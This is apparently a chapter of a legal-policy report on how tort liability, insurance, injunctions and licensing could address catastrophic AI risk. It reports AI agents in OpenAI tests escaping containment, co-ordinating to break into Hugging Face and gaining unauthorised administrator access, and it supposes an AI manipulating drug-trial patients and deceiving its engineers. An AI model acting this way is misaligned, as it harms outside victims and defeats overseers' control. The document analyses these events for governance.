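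Ramakrishnan disagrees about what negligence covers. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, a developer that released a dangerous model and argued that nobody could have made it safer would risk punitive damages. The precedent is a good one, but it concerns a product with no acceptable use. Because a frontier model has millions of acceptable uses, a jury could well find that releasing it was reasonable.

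### The six factors

Courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Many weigh the six factors in section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, applied all six factors to that summer's incidents and concluded that "it isn't a close call", but each factor is more open to argument than that conclusion suggests.

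- (a) *A high degree of risk to people, land or movable property.* Agents have already broken into real companies, and developers themselves warn of much worse. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic is not a high probability, and Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm, not stolen data.
- (b) *The likelihood that any harm will be great.* This is the strongest factor for bioweapons. The developer can answer that no AI catastrophe has happened. Great danger is also not enough, since Justice Pearson, in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co*, wrote that factors (a) and (b) alone cannot justify strict liability.
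- (c) *Inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care.* The Mondaq article cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions although the containment was working as designed. In the release case, however, filters and better security might have prevented the deaths. A developer that skips safeguards it could have finished is a poor fit for this factor.
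- (d) *How uncommon the activity is.* Only a few companies train frontier models. But millions of people use them, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers.
- (e) *Whether the place is inappropriate.* This makes sense for dynamite near houses. A model available online has no neighbourhood, though a judge might consider a computer connected to the internet the wrong place to test a hacking agent.
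- (f) *Whether the danger outweighs the value to the community.* AI helps doctors, programmers and scientists, which counts against strict liability. The families would ask the judge to weigh something narrower, the value of getting this model three months early without its filters.

Judges have usually been reluctant to add to the list. In the *Indiana Harbor* case, a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, explains why Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability. Starting from factor (c), he reasoned that if careful maintenance can prevent leaks, the threat of a negligence suit is enough to encourage it. Strict liability is useful when the only way to reduce accidents is to move the activity or do less of it. Jury-instruction notes from the Illinois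 Courts also cite a ruling that manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous.

The newer Third Restatement makes strict liability harder for victims' families to establish. It drops the activity's value as a direct factor, as *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) notes, which helps them a little. But it rules out strict liability for any activity in common usage, and it requires a serious risk of physical harm that remains even if everyone involved takes reasonable care. A terrorist's misuse of a model does not show such a risk, because the terrorist is not taking reasonable care. Courts have also generally refused to apply this form of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. It therefore has a fair chance of covering an agent that escapes from its developer's own tests and causes physical damage, but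 probably does not cover a released model that a criminal misuses.

### A bill to settle the question

Legislatures can declare an activity abnormally dangerous. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a template bill for states, would do this for developing, training and releasing frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published it in July 2026, and it has no legal force unless a state adopts it.

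Strict liability would begin at any of four levels of harm:

- 100 deaths;
- 500 substantial injuries or illnesses;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure; or
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill would count deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve months, not only in a single incident. This avoids a problem with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which ignores small crimes however many there are. But a medical chatbot that saved 10,000 lives in a year and contributed to 100 deaths through wrong but reasonable diagnoses would reach the first level. The developer would have to compensate the 100 families and would get no credit for the lives saved. With 99 deaths it would owe nothing under the bill, so a family might not know until the year was over whether the bill entitled it to compensation.

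The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. California already bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and that company could then seek shares from the rest. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after publication. Ordinary users, cloud providers, universities and companies that build products on the model would be exempt from the bill, though not from other laws.

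The bill would also stop developers from shifting liability by contract. The Future of Life Institute complains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that developers push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the underlying model. Terms of service could not waive victims' claims or send them to private arbitration. The bill would void any clause requiring someone else to cover a frontier developer's liability (to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" the developer).

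That last rule seems too broad. An insurance policy is a contract in which an insurer agrees to indemnify and defend the policyholder, so the bill, read literally, would cancel a developer's insurance for the catastrophes the bill covers and leave victims with less money. The institute surely didn't intend this, and a state adopting the text should add an exception for insurers.

### Europe's law on defective products

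The European Union chose a different kind of strict liability in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused their injury.

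The directive makes this easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive also bars a company from reducing what it owes because a third party's act contributed to the harm, which would help the families of people killed in a criminal's attack.

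Whether a model is defective because it helps criminals is still an open question. The families in the release case could argue that people are entitled to expect the safeguards the developer considered necessary. They might also cite the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, though a court would have to decide whether that duty counts as a product safety rule. A developer whose model had hidden its abilities could try another defence, which most member states allow, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would not be open to a developer whose managers had the test result.

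The EU's Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss suffered by individuals, but not losses suffered by businesses. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but Kierans and colleagues report that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. The national laws of the 27 member states still govern those claims.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

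None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. In the earlier example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm meant $1 billion in expected harm. Even a developer worth $200 billion would bear only $200 million of that ($200 billion ÷ 1,000), and its potential victims would bear the rest.

A judgment-proof developer like this will reject safeguards that are well worth their cost. Spending $300 million to halve the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $100 million. The developer also has no financial reason to care whether the disaster would cost $1 trillion or $5 trillion, since either would bankrupt it.

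Economists have long argued that negligence can work better than strict liability when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so it has more to gain from being careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion in damage. The first three columns below are Ramakrishnan's figures, and the last two follow from them.

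| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus developer's expected liability, if strict | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

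Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic safeguards because they have the lowest total cost, $60 million. Under negligence, if courts treat the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, the developer chooses those instead because it can spend $50 million on them and owe nothing.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive safeguards as well. The figures don't support this for a company that cares only about money. Even if courts required the comprehensive safeguards, the developer would do better to keep the basic ones and risk bankruptcy than to spend $200 million complying. Negligence therefore reduces the shortfall in the developer's incentive but doesn't eliminate it.

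### Punishing near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates patients into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can pay for this harm, but the same kind of misbehaviour could have been disastrous in a more powerful system. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers' expected liability to roughly match the harm they expect to cause.

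The size of each award depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If 1,000 occur for every $1 trillion catastrophe, each must cost the developer an extra $1 billion. If only ten occur, each must cost $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil accepts that the method fails for the most extreme risks if warnings are rare.

The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer, to a couple whose compensation was $1 million. It held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the patients in the drug trial proved losses of $5 million, the usual maximum would be $45 million, less than a twentieth of the $1 billion that Weil's method requires.

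Weil's best reply is that courts can also consider potential harm. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a business dispute with actual losses of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Almost everyone who would die in an AI catastrophe is outside the drug patients' lawsuit, so courts probably cannot adopt Weil's method at full scale. A legislature could get closer by charging developers for the risk itself and paying the money to the state, though the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

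Companies might also eliminate the near misses and leave the catastrophic risk in place. A developer could train its models not to deceive drug patients without making them any less likely to deceive its own engineers. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposed heavier damages where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A jury applying that formula would have to estimate how much preventing the small harm reduces the large risk, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure this.

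### Compulsory insurance

Insurance puts a price on risk before anyone is hurt. Suppose the law required $20 billion of cover for each release. The insurer would need about $20 million to cover its expected loss if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, and $200 million if missing safeguards raised it to 1 in 100. The extra $180 million would offset most of the $200 million head start in the earlier example, provided the insurer knew that the safeguards were missing.

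The main uncertainty is whether insurers would find out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, collects evidence on both sides. Some insurers have inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else pays for its accidents, so it improves safety only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs that effect.

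The same article argues that this is most likely under a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then have a reason to check the others, because it would help pay for their disasters. The rules would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because that would add no outside scrutiny and little new money. Developers are unlikely to set this up voluntarily, and ordinary policies almost always exclude damage from war, nuclear material and failures of critical infrastructure.

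The article also puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion, which is 2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. For a developer worth $200 billion, insurance would be more useful for providing outside inspection than for compensating victims. According to a Harvard College (2026) event notice, Weil's own plan includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. However, some states, including California, forbid insurers from covering the punitive damages Weil proposes.

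### Making developers pay for each other

Another way to find more money is to make the whole industry liable. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot, with each one's share depending on how risky it is. If the developer worth $200 billion caused $1 trillion of harm and had four equally risky competitors, each competitor would owe $200 billion of the remaining $800 billion.

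Friedman expects this to give competitors a reason to share safety tools and demand audits of each other, because each would face an expected cost of $200 million from the 1-in-1,000 chance. Friedman would normally make the responsible company use up all its own money first, so that companies don't rely on their competitors to pay.

The plan's weak point is its formula for riskiness, which Friedman suggests basing on computing power, model size and revenue from AI. None of these changes when managers release a model without its safeguards, so a careful company would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size. Using the results of outside safety audits would be fairer. The plan could also bankrupt the careful companies after a disaster, when the public might need their models and researchers to respond.

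American nuclear power has a similar arrangement, but with a cap on what operators owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government promise to cover part of any larger loss, and Congress added a pool shared by all reactor owners in 1975. Operators buy $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing and Congress decides what to do. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million and the shared pool wasn't needed.

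Kierans and colleagues find a useful precedent in the nuclear rules, under which an operator remains liable for damage by outsiders if its own security was inadequate. The same principle would make an AI developer pay if criminals stole a badly protected model.

Weil objects that a cap is a way to compensate victims and does little to prevent disasters. That is right, and in nuclear power the cap is accompanied by safety regulation. Reactor operators need a licence and must submit to government inspections, which do much to prevent accidents. American AI developers need no licence to release a model, so a cap alone would limit their losses without reducing the danger. A pool of $16 billion would also cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

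### The case against relying on damages

Liability can discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones. Suppose thousands of people ask a chatbot for the safe dose of a common medicine. They benefit from a correct answer and pay almost nothing for it, but one of them might use it for self-harm. A developer that is strictly liable for that person's death may train its model to refuse everyone. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, where lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market until Congress limited their liability.

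Weil answers that if the benefits of AI exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both, and governments can subsidise benefits that nobody pays for. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could design subsidies precise enough to reward a single useful medical answer. This objection is convincing for everyday advice but much weaker for bioweapons, because the filters in the release case would block a small set of answers that few honest users need.

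Courts are also slow. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, but the Supreme Court did not rule on punitive damages until 2008, when it cut the award from $2.5 billion to about $500 million. AI developers can replace a model several times in a year. Most cases also settle, which leaves no ruling for other companies to learn from. In 2025 a federal judge let a family's claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the parties settled in January 2026, before a final judgment.

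Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore give tort law a supporting role behind regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would give it the central role because it directly charges companies for the risks they impose on others. When a developer knowingly crosses a red line, the supporting role seems right. The families in the release case have good evidence of carelessness and a strong claim to punitive damages, but they can't sue until someone has died. A large enough catastrophe could also bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from functioning. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability because it is enormous, so even a functioning court might not make the developer pay as much as it could afford.

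## Injunctions from courts

In the release case, a judge can issue an injunction before anyone has died. If the company disobeys, the judge can fine it for every day it fails to comply and can jail the executives responsible.

A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before the defendant has replied, but in federal court it usually expires after 14 days. A preliminary injunction normally follows a hearing and lasts until trial. A permanent injunction comes only after the plaintiff has won, which can take years, so it cannot stop a release planned for next week.

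### The test for a preliminary injunction

The leading American case is about whales. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, because the noise could injure marine mammals. The Supreme Court sided with the Navy. It held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that:

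1. the plaintiff is likely to win the case;
2. without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair;
3. the balance of hardships favours the plaintiff; and
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

The appeals court had thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm could be enough for an injunction. The Supreme Court required the harm to be likely, and this requirement is the biggest obstacle in a case about catastrophic risk.

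Suppose a member of the testing team calls the state's attorney general three days before the managers release the model. The attorney general has a good chance of winning, because the published threshold, the test report and the unfinished safeguards are all in writing. A pandemic would be irreparable, but a 1-in-1,000 chance of one is not "likely" in any ordinary sense. The attorney general might do better to rely on the missing security. Thieves who copy the model can keep it forever, so if experts think a theft is more likely than not, the judge could treat that loss of control as the irreparable harm.

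Some judges have weighed probabilities instead of setting a minimum. In a 1986 case about hospital supplies, Judge Richard Posner proposed granting a preliminary injunction if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. In the earlier example, the early release carried an expected harm of $1 billion and was worth $200 million to the developer. If the attorney general has an 80% chance of winning, the left side is $800 million and the right side is $40 million. The injunction would be justified even if that chance were only one in five.

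The formula therefore favours stopping the release, but a literal reading of *Winter* might not allow a court to do so. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, pointed out that courts had long used a sliding scale, on which a very strong case could make up for a lower likelihood of harm. She didn't think the majority had abolished it, and federal appeals courts still disagree about how much of it survives.

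California's state courts don't have to follow *Winter*, and most of the lawsuits against AI developers discussed below are in state courts. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's supreme court made injunctions easier for governments to get. If a law expressly allows an injunction and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

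SB 53's penalty clause mentions only fines. In the release case, the attorney general would therefore probably turn to California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful business practice, here breaking SB 53.

### Nuisances that have not happened yet

A public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community, such as running a factory that fills a town with smoke. Governments usually sue to have the nuisance abated, which means ended and, if necessary, cleaned up. Under the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance, a court can stop a nuisance before it begins.

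In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. The waste had not injured anyone, but experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because it thought serious harm was highly probable.

The release case would fail that standard for the same reason it is weak under *Winter*. But Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately in *Wilsonville* that the required probability should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe. Under that approach, a small chance of a pandemic could justify a short delay. Ryan's view is better for catastrophic risks, since a court that waits until a pandemic is highly probable will almost always act too late. But his opinion was only a concurrence, and other courts don't have to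 adopt it.

Nuisance law is also hard to apply to a released model because the model doesn't harm the public until a criminal misuses it. Courts have split over whether nuisance law covers products that cause harm after other people acquire them. A California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products.

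### The Hugging Face breach

Nuisance law fits better when the danger escapes from the company's premises, as it did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented".

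The attack lasted about two and a half days. The California Department of Justice alleges that hundreds of agents co-ordinated their actions, and IBTimes UK puts the alleged number at about 700. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21 and later called it a "warning shot". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave.

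OpenAI has since reported to California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These reports do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to important OpenAI systems in another incident.

### California's lawsuit

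In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The lawsuit makes two claims, both still unproven.

The first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the second claim, public nuisance, Bonta argues that unsafe testing interferes with Californians' use of their property, including computers, and that the potential harm outweighs any social value of testing in this way. OpenAI could reply that developers discover dangerous abilities by testing for them. That is a good defence of testing, but a weaker defence of testing without adequate containment, which the state is challenging.

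To show that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, Bonta cites nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and alleges that it deliberately removed protections from models during experiments. He also alleges that in the weeks before the breach OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. Ignoring the signs would be a more serious fault than missing them, because staff would have to have noticed them first. The difference would matter a great deal in a criminal trial but matters less for an injunction, which is meant to prevent further harm rather than punish. It is still relevant to an injunction because a company that ignored warnings once is more likely to do it again.

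California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it acquired that way. At $2,500 per violation, the penalties would total only $400,000 if a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities. Even with a higher count, the injunction and the loss of profits are probably more serious threats to the company.

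OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out is a weak legal defence, because a company can't excuse its own conduct by pointing to others that do the same. Its new safeguards are more relevant, because courts issue injunctions to prevent future violations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the breach the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. OpenAI could therefore argue that it has already fixed the problem, but judges are wary of that argument when a company changed its behaviour only after an investigation began.

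### Does the case depend on SB 53?

SB 53 does not appear on the complaint's title page or in its introduction. The state could still bring it into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws.

If Bonta relies on SB 53, the state could compare what OpenAI did with a written standard, the company's published framework. The judge would not have to decide from scratch how safe a test environment should be. The allegation that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies" would be enough only if those policies were part of the published framework.

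Without SB 53, the judge would have to decide whether the testing was unreasonable or the company's statements misleading. Bonta could win on either ground without establishing where a catastrophic-risk threshold lies. OpenAI might also argue that a judge shouldn't add to the rules the legislature has already chosen for frontier models. That argument looks weak because California law protects conduct that a statute expressly authorises, and SB 53 doesn't authorise anyone to test models in a leaky environment.

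### Florida's lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The case originally concerned harm to ChatGPT's users and people around them. The state had reviewed the chat logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety, and that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, causes behavioural addiction and collects children's data without proper parental oversight.

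Florida's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These allegations are also unproven, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting.

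On September 28, Uthmeier asked for much more in a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction, which would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. Other requests listed in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) include barring minors in Florida from ChatGPT and forbidding the company to misrepresent its product as safe or human. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

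Uthmeier relies heavily on statements by people at OpenAI. Altman told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans could control them. Paul Christiano, a new board member, saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes Uthmeier's brief, where he calls this a rare case in which the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the injunction. This overstates OpenAI's position, because OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry and has not agreed to an order that binds it alone. The statements are still good evidence that the company takes the danger seriously.

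The motion's main weakness is that the remedy goes beyond the alleged wrong. If a court found that OpenAI had deceived parents about ChatGPT, it could order the company to stop deceiving them. It is much harder to see why that finding would justify control over every future model, including ones that no Floridian ever uses. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the statute behind the request provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", while OpenAI is based in California. Bonta asked for less, but his order would bind a company in the court's own state and address the unsafe testing that the state complains about.

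OpenAI paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida's motion, after an agent got out of another test environment. Florida wants someone outside OpenAI to decide when it is safe to resume.

### How precise the orders would be

Two other groups of plaintiffs want courts to restrict AI development. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, mostly over chatbot harms. The states co-ordinated these suits but filed them separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law.

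| Plaintiff | Order sought on AI development | Could a judge tell whether the company had complied? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Monitoring and secure testing environments | Yes, with expert help, by inspecting the systems and their logs |
| Florida | No new models without a third party's safeguards and approval | Yes as to approval, but the approver would need a standard to apply |
| Eight states | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No, because nobody has an accepted test for this |
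| Four nonprofits | Nothing more capable than each developer's best system on November 12, and no AI-directed research into more capable AI | Only with an agreed measure of capability |

Judges must describe what they forbid clearly enough for the defendant to obey, since disobedience can lead to jail. The nonprofits' freeze would be hard to define that clearly because of the measurement problems discussed earlier. A new model might be better at programming and worse at biology than the old one, and the parties could argue for months about whether it was "more capable". Phil Aronyanu, who runs one of the nonprofits, accepts that any halt must define what has to stop and how outsiders would verify it, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. Such a definition would need a named test and a fixed score, which existing law doesn't supply.

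### Who can sue

An attorney general can sue over a public nuisance without being a victim of it, but a private person in California has to show a special injury, meaning one different in kind from the public's. Hugging Face could probably show one. Someone who fears that the model in the release case will start a pandemic could not, because everyone else faces the same danger.

Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they have to spend resources responding to nearly daily AI crises, which may be enough. In 2023 California's supreme court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna over a policy that threatened the association's mission, because the association had diverted staff time to fighting it. The nonprofits would have to show that they spent the resources on their usual work, not on preparing the lawsuit. Federal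 courts are stricter, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from doctors' groups that opposed an abortion drug. Legislatures could remove the uncertainty by letting named groups, such as a developer's safety staff, ask a court to enforce a threshold.

### Proving a danger that has not materialised

The nonprofits' best evidence also comes from the companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That statement is close to an admission that money could not repair the harm, but it does not show that the harm is likely. Amodei's estimate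 is about the whole future of AI, not any one model that a judge could stop. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the case for a freeze is much harder to make.

A legislature can decide in advance how courts should weigh the competing harms. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardise an endangered species, and in *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, the snail darter. The justices refused to weigh the fish against the money spent on the dam, because Congress had already decided which mattered more. (Congress exempted the dam the following year.) An AI statute could likewise direct courts to stop any release above a threshold until the required safeguards are in place. That instruction would have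 to be explicit, because in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) the Supreme Court applied the full *Winter* test to a federal labour agency's request for an injunction on the ground that Congress had not clearly told courts to do otherwise.

Florida's motion similarly relies on a statute. Uthmeier argues that the state needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which it can do by establishing that it will probably win. That standard would make the case easier to prove, but the state would still have to connect its claims about ChatGPT to the development of new models.

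### Free speech

Developers may object that an injunction against software restricts speech. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting has had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is unsettled. The judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to treat it as speech at that early stage.

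In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against a website offering a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did, not any idea it expressed. On this reasoning, California's demand for secure testing environments should survive a challenge, since an agent that breaks into someone else's computer isn't expressing an idea. An order to add bioweapons filters is harder to defend because it depends on the content of the answers.

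In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An injunction against publishing a model's weights might be constitutional and still fail in practice, because one leaked copy would make it nearly useless.

### Technical knowledge and supervision

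Few judges could tell a secure test environment from an insecure one, but they can appoint their own experts. For a long-running order, they can also appoint a monitor to inspect the company and report back. The 2002 judgment in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts who could read the company's source code and interview its staff. Microsoft paid for the committee, which operated until 2011.

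A monitor for an AI developer would need similar access to test logs, safety reports and unreleased models. Outside experts from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, have already investigated parts of the Hugging Face incident. A monitor would have an advantage over evaluators a company invites, because the judge could punish the company for withholding evidence and could keep trade secrets under seal.

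Monitoring can still fail badly. In 2017 a federal judge placed the utility PG&E on five years' probation after a gas explosion in California killed eight people, and a monitor oversaw its safety work. By Judge William Alsup's count, PG&E's equipment started at least 31 wildfires during those years, killing 113 people. A monitor at an AI developer would have less to inspect, because the developer runs its most dangerous tests in a few data centres, while PG&E had more than 100,000 miles of power lines to maintain. But a monitor who only writes reports could learn about an escape as late as OpenAI did. The order should let the monitor halt a test at once and require the judge to review that decision within a day or two.

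Judges also dislike orders that require years of supervision, and an AI developer's systems change so fast that detailed instructions could soon be out of date. In the release case, the judge could avoid most of these problems by forbidding the release until the monitor confirms that the filters and security meet the framework's requirements. The developer would then control how long the order lasted, and the judge would have to supervise only two safeguards for one model.

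## Government orders and licences that stop a model

An injunction depends on somebody suing. A legislature can also let an official stop a model directly by emergency order, or require the developer to get a licence before starting. Under an emergency order, the developer can proceed until the government intervenes, and the government must prove the danger. A licence requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot proceed until the government accepts that the model is safe enough.

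The default matters most when the evidence is weak. The Claude Opus 4.5 trial described earlier ended just below Anthropic's warning level, too close to be conclusive. An official who had to prove on that evidence that the model was dangerous would probably fail, and the model would stay on sale. A developer that had to prove it was safe would probably fail too, and the model would stay in the laboratory.

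### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for an emergency order is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the loosely defined term discussed earlier. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary has to start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of the danger. If the managers in the release case received one, these would be the outer limits:

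| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, or explains in writing why the danger is too close for that |
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for a decision, which is due within 30 days of the request |
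| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order with a full written finding has replaced it |
| About 135 | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting its hearing on day 0. The decision is then due by day 30, and the order lapses a week after the decision. If the hearing is still undecided on day 45, the order lapses, and the Secretary can issue neither a final order nor a second provisional one on the same facts.

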